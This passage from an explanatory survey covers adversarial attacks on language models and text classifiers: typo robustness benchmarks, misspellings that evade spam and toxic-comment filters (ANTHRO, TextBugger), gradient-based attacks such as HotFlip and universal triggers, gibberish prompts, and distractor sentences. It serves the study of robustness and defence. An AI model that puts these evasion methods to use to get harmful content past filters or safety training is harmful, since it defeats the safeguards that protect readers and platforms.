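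- It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key.
- It adds an extra letter, as if the typist had hit two keys at once.
- It leaves a letter out.
- It swaps two adjacent letters, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them ("furiously" → "furioulsy").

MulTypo does not alter numbers, whether they appear as digits or words. This avoids the problem in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics tests, where a typo could change the correct answer.

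Zhao and colleagues asked readers which sentences contained natural-looking typos. English readers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from a simpler program that didn't take the keyboard into account. Arabic was the exception, with averages of 6.0 for MulTypo and 6.6 for the simpler program. The test was demanding because two-thirds of the sentences had a typo rate of 40% or 70%, far higher than most people would leave in a message.

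The researchers tested 18 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems and translating. With typos in 10% of the words, Qwen's results on the sentence-pair task hardly changed, but its score on questions about a passage fell from just over 50 to about 45. Mathematics scores fell more at high typo rates. With typos in 70% of the words, Qwen's score fell from about 40 to about 27.

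Larger models were not always more robust. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found that typos and spacing changes lowered the scores of even the largest models it tested by several points, and that commercial frontier models were similarly susceptible.

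The losses also varied by language. This table shows what share of its score each family lost at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over the tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | gained 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

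Qwen lost less in German, French and Russian than in English, although Zhao and colleagues describe English as the most robust language in all three families. OLMo's small loss in Bengali probably means little, since it scored only 20.3 there without typos and its score had little room to fall. A low starting score may also explain why, in *LANTERN* (2026), typos steadily lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

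The method of imitating people's errors makes a large difference to the result. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with the simpler program and with real edits from Wikipedia, using one Gemma model and four languages. On mathematics problems with a typo rate of 40%, the model scored 42.7 with MulTypo's errors, 36.2 with the Wikipedia edits and 26.0 with the simpler program's errors. Random letter changes therefore seem to overstate the harm from ordinary typos. MulTypo may understate it, because its errors did the least damage in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate. But some of the Wikipedia edits replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which isn't a typo, and part of the gap in mathematics may come from MulTypo's rule about numbers.

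### When software turns one slip into several wrong characters

MulTypo doesn't cover Japanese or Chinese, which people usually type through an input method editor (IME). A Japanese typist enters the sounds of a word in Roman letters, and the IME converts them into Japanese characters. For example, "sanka" becomes 参加 ("participation"). If the typist enters "sanak" instead, the IME can produce 三亜k, which means nothing and shares no character with the intended word.

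In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated five kinds of input error on 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered 10% of the characters or words that each kind of error could affect and left the answer options unchanged. The table shows the average accuracy of eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters.

| Error | Example | Accuracy |
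|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Two Roman letters swapped before conversion | "sanka" → "sanak" → 三亜k | 56.2% |
| One Roman letter replaced before conversion | "tango" (word) → "hango" → 派n後 | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 参加 (participation) → 酸化 (oxidation) | 60.5% |
| English word typed with the IME on | "tanh" → たｎｈ | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Roman letters and digits | "AI" → "ＡＩ" | 61.0% |

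The swaps and replacements lowered accuracy most on commonsense questions, where the average fell from 84.7% to 73.8% and 73.0% respectively. Choosing a homophone of the intended word had almost no effect, even when it changed the meaning completely. In a question about game consoles, the error turned "as of 2024" (現在, *genzai*) into "2024 original sin" (原罪, also *genzai*), and the model still answered correctly. The rest of the question was enough to identify the console.

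The last three averages may overstate robustness, because those errors can only affect questions that contain Roman letters, digits or a word from a short list of sound-alikes, and many Japanese questions contain none of these. Swaps and replacements may be rarer in practice than in the experiment, because the typist sees the converted text on the screen and would probably notice an error like 三亜k and retype it. A wrong word with the right sound is easier to miss, but it did little harm in these tests.

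Korean has a related problem because its letters combine into syllable blocks. A typo inside a block either produces a different valid syllable or leaves a stray letter outside any block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that increasing model size alone did not solve the problem.

### Typos in questions about health and law

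Accidental typos matter more when someone acts on the model's answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typos to cancer-patient messages written by GPT-4 and to health questions from Reddit. They inserted or replaced letters at 3% of the positions in each text, producing phrases such as "over the pastV feWw days". Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, then advised the patient.

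Models can give different advice when run twice on the same message, so the researchers measured how much more often the advice changed with typos than when they reran the original. Advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed about 7.0 percentage points more often, and advice on whether to see a clinician changed 3.1 points more often. Typos also made models 1.9 points more likely to withdraw a recommendation to see a clinician.

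In a separate test on 1,333 medical cases, typos reduced diagnostic accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on whether the model read a case description or talked to a simulated patient. But converting all the text to lower case reduced accuracy by 6.3% to 7.7%, so the models seem to have reacted to changes in the form of the text in general. Capitals in the middle of words also aren't typical typing slips, and Gourabathina and colleagues plan to repeat the work with errors that people have made.

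Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects, even with heavier typos, in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They tested three models on sentiment classification, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about medical notes. Across 24 combinations of model, task and typo rate, scores rose in 4, fell by less than 5% in 11 and fell by between 5% and 50% in 9. Removing words did more harm, cutting scores by more than half in 4 of 24 combinations.

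Some of those improvements may not reflect better understanding. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was labeled "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm, which is a reasonable answer. When typos damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected label and its score rose.

The evidence for law is less direct. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that models will do worse for people who write their own legal questions than for lawyers. For typos, it bases this prediction on general studies of language models and calls for tests with legal questions.

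### Misspelled spam and filter evasion

In the early 2000s, spammers misspelled words to get past email filters. Many filters scored a message by its words, so a word that had often appeared in spam counted against it. Spammers could avoid this penalty by replacing "Viagra" with "v1@gra", which had not often appeared in spam. In response, Lee and Ng built a program that used the characters in a message to infer the words the spammer probably meant.

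A spammer whose message gets blocked can try another spelling, so the spellings that stay in use are mostly those that have already passed some filter. This search is slow, done by hand and without access to the filter's scores, but unlike ordinary typing, it selects for harmful misspellings.

People who post insults online misspell words for the same reason, and also for emphasis or mockery, as in "democRATs". Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, built an attack called ANTHRO from such spellings. They collected more than 600,000 variants from about 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries. They chose sources with a lot of offensive language because people disguise offensive words most often.

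ANTHRO finds and uses the variants in four steps:

1. It gives every word in the collection a code based on its sound. The code keeps the first two letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, reading lookalikes such as "0" and "@" as letters. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both get the code DE5263.
2. For each word in the text under attack, it looks up the spellings with the same code and keeps those that differ by at most one character, ignoring capitals.
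3. It ranks the words in the text by their importance to the classifier.
4. Starting with the most important word, it substitutes the spelling that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and continues until the label changes.

People wrote every spelling, but a program chooses which ones to use by querying the classifier. Some of the 600,000 variants are probably accidental typos, since it is impossible to tell from a spelling like "ammazon" alone whether it was deliberate.

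### How well ANTHRO works

Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, an earlier attack that invents typo-like spellings by rule, and with a combined attack that could choose spellings from either. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The table gives average attack success rates over the three tasks, first for the classifier alone and then with software that removes accents, replaces lookalike characters and corrects spelling before the text reaches the classifier.

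| Attack | BERT | BERT with cleaning | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| Combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

The paper's headline figures, about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, are for the combined attack against cleaned text. Human-written variants alone did worse than TextBugger on BERT and better on RoBERTa. One reason for the weaker result on BERT is that this version ignores capitals, so "democRATs" and "democrats" are the same input. Spelling correction did little against ANTHRO on RoBERTa because people's misspellings follow few fixed rules, and the attack needs only one misspelling that the corrector misses.

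ANTHRO's main advantage was in how readers judged its text. Le and colleagues showed people an original comment with one version from each attack, and asked which version kept the meaning better and which was more likely written by a human. ANTHRO scored 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for seeming human with crowd workers, and 0.75 and 0.70 with professional annotators, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The paper claims improvements of 50% and 40% by comparing these scores with 0.5.

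Readers preferred "dummb" to TextBugger's "dub", for example, because "dub" is another word. Some judged a spelling by whether they had seen it on Reddit or YouTube. The study shows that people's own variants are more valid and natural than TextBugger's, but because readers compared two altered texts, it doesn't show whether they would find either one natural on its own.

Le and colleagues defended against ANTHRO by training a classifier on the sound codes of words instead of their spellings. Most of ANTHRO's variants have the same code as the original word, so its success rate fell to between 2% and 15%. The combined attack still succeeded on 86% of toxic comments, because the misspellings that TextBugger invents often change the sound.

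### Average loss and worst-case loss

Tests with accidental typos measure how often a model is right when people type as they normally do. Attacks measure how often it stays right when someone picks the misspelling. In the notation used earlier for robust accuracy, with D(x) for the misspelled versions of a text x that people produce and how often they produce each one:

```
accuracy under ordinary errors = average over (x, y) of  P( f(x') = y ),  with x' drawn from D(x)
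```

Robust accuracy uses the worst result in the perturbation set instead of the probability P. Suppose a comment has 200 possible misspellings and 2 of them change a classifier's answer. If all 200 are equally likely, a random misspelling causes an error 1% of the time, but an attacker who can test all 200 will always find one that does.

The average also depends on how many people make typos. Joshi and colleagues cite research that found typos in about 14% of health-related search queries. If the same share of patients' messages contained typos, and accuracy on those messages fell by the 7% that Gourabathina and colleagues measured, accuracy over all messages would fall by about 1%. Nearly all of that loss would still fall on the patients who make many typos. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that these include people with limited English or little experience with technology.

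Le and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on Perspective API, which publishers use to detect toxic comments and which comes from Google's Jigsaw unit. They found that its precision was 0.95 on unaltered comments, 0.90 when human-written variants replaced a random 25% of the words, and 0.82 when they replaced 50%. Under the combined attack, it fell to 0.12. That attack could also use TextBugger's spellings, so the search for harmful variants accounts for only part of the difference. But a service that looks dependable on ordinary misspellings can fail on most comments from someone who can test spellings against it.

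## Examples computed from a model's gradients

An attacker who has a model's parameters can use its gradients to estimate which edits are likely to cause errors, instead of testing them all. HotFlip does this for single characters, and Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to change "mood" to "mooP". People can still read most of HotFlip's examples because its rules allow only small edits. Later attacks use the same calculation with looser rules, and some of them produce strings that no person would write.

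### How HotFlip estimates the effect of a flip

The classifier that HotFlip attacked takes in each character as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 among zeros. In a made-up alphabet of five characters (d, m, o, t and P), "d" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "P" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Replacing "d" with "P" therefore adds (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) to that character's vector. The vector for the whole edit has zeros at every other position in the text because the other characters don't change.

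The gradient contains one partial derivative for every character at every position. HotFlip multiplies each entry of the flip vector by the matching derivative and adds up the results. All but two of the entries are zero, which leaves a simple difference:

```
estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x_j(b) − ∂J/∂x_j(a)
```

J is the loss, a is the current character at position j, b is its replacement, and x_j(b) is the entry for b at that position.

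The table below applies the formula to the word "mood", with invented derivatives.

| Position | Current character | d | m | o | t | P | Best flip | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | m → P | 0.3 |
| 2 | o | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | o → P | 0.3 |
| 3 | o | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | o → t | 0.2 |
| 4 | d | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | d → P | 1.7 |

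At position 4, changing "d" to "P" gives 1.1 − (−0.6) = 1.7, the highest of the 16 possible flips. The next highest at that position is changing "d" to "t", which gives 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1. HotFlip would reject this flip because it produces "moot", a known word that might change the meaning. All 20 derivatives come from one forward and one backward pass through the model.

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips, because each later character moves one place to the right. To turn "you" into "yoTu", it flips "u" to "T" and the empty place after it to "u". It adds up the gradient differences for all N flips and divides by √(2N), the length of the combined flip vector, so that longer chains don't score higher just because they have more terms. It treats a deletion the same way, except that the later characters move left.

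### The cost of a longer search

One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps a fixed number of partly altered texts, extends each by one edit and keeps the versions with the highest total score. It computes a new gradient after every edit, because each edit can change the effect of the next.

With b texts in the beam and at most r edits, the gradient method takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible flip on the classifier would take on the order of brL|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| the size of the alphabet. For the 98-character Soweto sentence, with a beam of 10, a limit of 9 edits and an alphabet of 52 letters, the gradient method takes about 90 passes in each direction. Exhaustive testing takes 90 × 98 × 52, or about 459,000, forward passes. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much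 computation as a forward pass, exhaustive testing takes about 1,700 times as much computation as the gradient method.

### Effects on the classifier and on readers

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news items into four topics. Using a beam of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with a confidence of at least 0.9 for more than 90% of the items. When the required confidence was only 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, which would be about four in the Soweto sentence. A black-box program that made random character changes was much less successful.

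Such small edits may work because the classifier builds a vector for each word from its characters, and one edit can move that vector close to those of unrelated words. The closest words to "loral", an altered form of "local", were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five.

HotFlip's edits misled people far less than the classifier. At least three crowd workers labelled each of 600 news items, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly before any edits. HotFlip had altered 300 of them, and the classifier then mislabelled all 300. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

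This is good evidence that gradients can be used to find edits that people read without much trouble. It supports validity more than naturalness, because a reader can often tell a news item's topic from a few intact words and may still notice that "mooP" looks strange.

Because HotFlip needs little computation, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also generate new adversarial examples throughout training. To save time, they ran a single backward pass and applied the flips estimated to increase the loss most all at once, changing 20% of the characters in each text. They compared this with two other ways of making the model more robust.

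| Training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With gradient-chosen noise in the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Hardening with HotFlip examples worked best and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text, whereas hardening with Charmer examples had lowered BERT's accuracy on such text by about five points. Adding noise to the character vectors helped less, perhaps because the noisy vectors don't represent any real characters.

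The attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between the quick version of HotFlip used in training and the full beam search used in the test. The test covered only flips, so it doesn't show how well the hardened classifier would resist insertions and deletions.

### From characters to words

HotFlip can also replace whole words, by representing each word as a one-hot vector with a place for every word in the vocabulary. This makes it much easier to change the meaning of the text, for example by replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review.

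Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added constraints. The original word and its replacement had to have similar vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech. The attack couldn't replace stopwords or swap one form of a word for another. Under these constraints, changing one or two words made a film-review classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had originally labelled correctly.

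In one example, the original review reads "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The attack changed "good" to "terrific". The review is still just as negative, but the classifier presumably gave the stronger praise too much weight. There were few such cases for the gradient-based attack to find under these rules.

### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, did without constraints on meaning and grammar. They looked for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen answer when someone adds it to any input. In a form equivalent to theirs:

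```
best trigger = the t that minimises  average over x of  J( f(t + x), target label )
```

Here t + x is the trigger followed by the text x. The attacker wants a low loss because the label is now the wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. The search works in four steps:

1. It puts a starting trigger, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of reviews.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for each trigger position and averages it over the batch.
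3. It estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary at each position. If e is the current token's vector and e′ the candidate's, the estimated change in loss is (e′ − e) · ∇J.
4. It calculates the real loss for the most promising candidates, keeps the best triggers and repeats the process.

The formula in step 3 gives the same estimate as HotFlip's, because looking up a token's vector is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all token vectors.

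For a sentiment classifier, the search returned the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express sentiment, such as "terrible", from the search. Most readers would probably still recognise a positive review after three odd words, which makes the examples valid, but nobody would think the reviewer had written those words.

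Some triggers are ordinary words. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the start of hypotheses that did follow made one model label 99.43% of them as contradictions. The researchers then ranked words by how strongly they were associated with each label in the dataset, and "nobody" came first for contradictions. "No", which they took directly from this ranking, lowered accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis followed to 2.26%. An attacker could have found "no" by counting words, without using gradients. These examples are less clearly valid than the film reviews because a reader might take "nobody" or "no" as a real negation.

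In question answering, one trigger sequence built around the words "new york" made a model answer "new york" to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where". When Wallace and colleagues shortened these questions to the single word "where", the attack always succeeded. The model evidently chose text that looked like a place and made little use of the rest of the question.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers (2026)* attributes the nonsense in longer triggers to a search that updates each token separately, and describes later work that generates the whole trigger at once.

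### Why the estimate can be wrong

A derivative describes how the loss changes over a very small step, but replacing a token is a large step, and the loss may rise and fall along the way.

Suppose the loss is 1 + 2s − 2.5s² (an invented curve) after moving a fraction s of the way from one token to another. At s = 0 the loss is 1 and its slope is 2, so the first-order estimate is that the full replacement will raise the loss by 2. But at s = 1 the loss is 0.5, so the attacker has picked an edit that lowers the loss by 0.5 and helps the model.

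The usual remedy is to use the estimate only to choose a shortlist. The attack in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) takes the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position and calculates the real loss for each. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) takes smaller steps instead. It searches for glitch tokens, which a model can't repeat correctly when asked. The search applies the estimate only to the 32 tokens whose vectors are closest to the current one, where it should be most accurate. On average across ten open models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found.

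In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the ranking on a current kind of model, the small open language model Gemma 2 2B. They aimed to activate particular features inside the model, not to cause wrong answers, but they used the same estimate. When they drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, tokens near the bottom of that list improved the prompt almost as often as those near the top, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

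The search also depended on chance, as runs that began with the same prompt often reached very different activations. The typical spread was 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. A search without gradients, which built prompts from words with a high probability under the model, beat the gradient search on 43.6% of the features. Gradients therefore gave only a modest advantage, at least for this task.

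### Why subword tokens get in the way of typos

HotFlip can search for typos because the model it attacks takes each character as a separate input. In a model with subword tokens, the gradient instead estimates the effect of replacing one token with another, and most typos are not one-for-one replacements. When "young" becomes "youneg", one token turns into two, "you" and "neg", and every later token shifts by one position. The gradient at the position of "young" has an entry for each token in the vocabulary but none for pairs of tokens.

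The attacker can't avoid this problem by taking derivatives with respect to the letters, because the tokeniser splits text by fixed rules. A changed letter either produces different tokens or doesn't, with nothing in between. HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips that stops at the end of the word. Treating the shift the same way would work badly, because the chain would run to the end of the text and add an error at every step.

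A search over tokens may also place "you" and "ng" side by side. As text they spell "young", which the tokeniser turns into one token, so the model receives a different input from the one the search tested. Wu and colleagues excluded tokens that changed when converted to text and back.

Sun et al. and Gan et al. avoided both problems by using gradients only to choose a word, then testing actual typos on the model. Testing is still necessary because models can often rebuild words from unfamiliar pieces, as *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) notes.

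### Why models respond to unreadable strings

A search that can choose every token in a prompt usually returns gibberish, and large language models often respond to this gibberish in predictable ways. Some researchers have used such searches to find strings that weaken a model's safety training. Others study harmless strings to learn why the gibberish works.

Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed that many ordinary prompts have an unreadable counterpart with a similar effect. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, give an example in which several models are more likely to explain how stars form after "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after "What leads to the creation of new stars?"

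To compare an original prompt p* with a candidate p, researchers have the model write n continuations of p* and check how probable each one is after either prompt:

```
distance = average over i of  [ log P(d_i | p*) − log P(d_i | p) ]
```

Here d_i is the i-th continuation. The distance is zero if every continuation is as likely after the gibberish as after the original. The search changes tokens to reduce this distance.

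Rakotonirina and colleagues took such prompts apart. They searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, an open model, produce a particular continuation word for word, and then removed, replaced and shuffled the tokens in 208 of them. The prompts turned out to be less mysterious than they look:

- The last token matters most and usually leads naturally into the output. One prompt contained the word "critics" among unrelated fragments and ended with an opening quotation mark. The model continued with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."
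- About 20% of the tokens do nothing. The search has to fill ten places even if it needs fewer.
- Some tokens are fillers. Removing them changes the output, but many unrelated tokens would serve equally well.
- Others act as keywords, and only related words can replace them. "Iran" could stand in for "Tehran", for example.

Individual words also kept some of their meaning. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt, the output changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Word order mattered too, since shuffling the tokens nearly always destroyed the output.

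The same tests gave similar results on ordinary English. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing what the model wrote next, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. The gibberish therefore seems to work because models rely heavily on a few words and the most recent token when they process any text.

Unreadable and natural prompts do differ inside the model, however. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) studied 17 open models and found that the unreadable prompts used rarer tokens than natural ones. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart from a small number of the model's internal activations. Setting these activations to zero generally impaired the unreadable prompts no more than the natural ones, so the activations that distinguish the unreadable prompts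 are probably not what makes them work. None of the 17 models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and Rakotonirina and colleagues' largest had 12 billion, so neither study directly tests much larger models.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested larger models. They shuffled the words of a short text, added exclamation marks and then used gradients from two small models to replace tokens, looking for a string that the small models could translate back into the original. Other models then answered plain-English questions about the resulting string. Some questions were about invented facts, which the models couldn't have learned in training, and others were easy mathematics problems.

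| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: after search | Mathematics: original | Mathematics: shuffled | Mathematics: after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |

The search helped, since every model did better on its strings than on the shuffled text. But GPT-4o could already answer 61% of the factual questions from shuffled words, so the remaining vocabulary was often enough. The mathematics problems depend more on how the words fit together, and GPT-4o lost almost half of its accuracy on them even after the search.

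Duan and colleagues also removed tokens one at a time and found that those from the original text had the most influence. The models apparently identify these words and reconstruct their order, with help from the question. When the researchers excluded the original words from the search, the results were much worse. The strings are thus closer to badly damaged English than to a separate language that only models can process.

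### Searching for readable prompts

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that searches return gibberish because of what they leave out. A typical search looks for the prompt q that makes a wanted answer a most probable, so it minimises −log P(a | q). Nothing in this expression depends on whether anyone would write q. Bayes' rule suggests a second term:

```
minimise  −log P(a | q) − log P(q)
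```

P(q) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt itself, which is high for fluent text and very low for gibberish.

With this term added, a gradient search on 371 questions and answers, using a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, found prompts that made the answer about as likely as the real question did but were still much less fluent. Nando Tezoh and colleagues produced the most fluent prompts of those compared with a sampling method that uses no gradients, although these prompts made the answer slightly less likely than the real questions did. The method repeatedly proposes to replace, insert or delete tokens, takes the new ones from a language model, and accepts or rejects each proposal according to how the probabilities change.

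Cardoso and colleagues added a similar penalty for unlikely text to their gradient search, with no more success. Stronger penalties produced weaker activations, and three raters found the prompts from a moderate penalty no easier to interpret.

The sampler's advantage may come partly from its starting point. The sampler began with a fluent question from a model trained to generate questions from answers, while the gradient searches it was compared with began with random tokens. HotFlip also starts from fluent text, a human-written news item, and can change at most a tenth of the characters.

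## Word changes, added sentences and attacks written by people

An attacker can also leave the spelling alone and replace whole words, add a sentence or reword the text. Both programs and people can do this. Researchers often call such attacks "human-interpretable", which can mean three different things:

- **Readable:** a person can read the text with its intended meaning.
- **Natural:** a person would believe that someone wrote it.
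- **Explainable:** a person can state the rule by which the change works, and could use that rule to cause errors in other texts.

The table applies these tests to a typo, a synonym swap and an unreadable string from earlier sections.

| Example | Readable? | Natural? | Explainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beautiful" → "beuatiful" | Yes | Yes, as an ordinary slip | Partly: "swap two inner letters" describes the edit but doesn't predict which swap will work |
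| "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" | Yes, with some effort | Doubtful | Partly: "use a near-synonym" doesn't predict which synonym will work |
| "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" | Barely | No | No: nobody could write another such string by hand |

An attack found with gradients can still be explainable. One example is Wallace and colleagues' trigger "nobody", a word that often appears in contradictions.

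### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of passages without changing the original text. The passages came from SQuAD, the question-answering dataset on which Sun and colleagues later tested typos. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a model answered correctly. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

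Their method, AddSent, writes such sentences in four steps. Here it starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one, in this case "Central Park".
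3. It combines the two using about 50 handwritten rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent produces up to five sentences, tries each one on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer, so it needs only a few queries and no gradients.

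Typos and synonym swaps exploit oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer even though the meaning stays the same. AddSent exploits the opposite weakness, which Jia and Liang call overstability. The model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

Across sixteen published models, AddSent lowered the average score for overlap with the correct answer from 75.4 to 36.4. On the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

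People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because of the scoring method. Different groups of people answered each version of a passage, and only the worst result counted, so an ordinary slip by one group could lower the score. When the researchers added just one approved sentence, chosen at random, people scored 89.2, so the examples are mostly valid.

Jia and Liang also built AddAny, which adds ten words without regard to grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word from the question, then keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected score. The search produces gibberish even though it uses no gradients, and it can take thousands of queries. AddAny lowered the average score of the four main models from 75.7 to 6.7, while AddSent lowered it to 31.3.

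Much of the effect of AddAny's strings comes from repeating words from the question. A version limited to common words lowered the average score only to 46.1. Strings chosen against one model lowered its score to 7.6, but the other three models still scored between 54 and 61 on the same strings. AddSent's sentences transferred much better to other models, probably because they exploit a weakness that the models share.

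Training on AddSent's sentences raised one model's score under the attack from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, little better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) tries to prevent this by putting the added sentences in random places and varying the fake answers.

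### Rewriting rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for explainable attacks that keep the meaning of a text. Their program finds search-and-replace rules as follows:

1. It translates a sentence into French and Portuguese and back into English, which produces many paraphrases.
2. It scores how well each paraphrase keeps the meaning and discards those below a threshold.
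3. It keeps the paraphrases that change the model's answer and turns each into several possible rules. If "Which color is it?" causes an error and "What color is it?" doesn't, the candidates include "What → Which" and "What NOUN → Which NOUN".
4. It discards rules that keep the meaning less than 90% of the time. "What → Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
5. It picks a short list of rules that together cause errors on as many different sentences as possible, and a person checks the list.

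The score in step 2 compares the paraphrase x′ with the original sentence x:

```
score = min( 1,  P(x' | x) / P(x | x) )
```

P(x′ | x) is the probability that translating x and back gives x′, and P(x | x) is the probability of getting the original sentence again. Dividing the first by the second makes scores comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them. The researchers used crowdworkers' judgements to set the threshold at 0.0008, so a paraphrase could be a thousand times less likely than the original sentence and still pass.

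The last column below gives the share of a model's correct answers that each rule made wrong.

| Task | Rule | Example | Answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | ? → ?? | "How long is the Rhine??" (1,230 km → more than 1,050,000) | 3% |
| Questions about an image | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which color is the jet?" (gray → white) | 3.9% |
| Questions about an image | color → colour | "What colour is the tray?" (pink → green) | 2.2% |
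| Sentiment of film reviews | film → movie | "Excellent movie." (positive → negative) | 1% |

These changes are readable, natural and explainable. Some have an obvious cause, such as the lack of questions beginning with "Which" in the image model's training data. But each rule affects only a few answers, whereas an attack that searches for a separate edit to each text can make most answers wrong.

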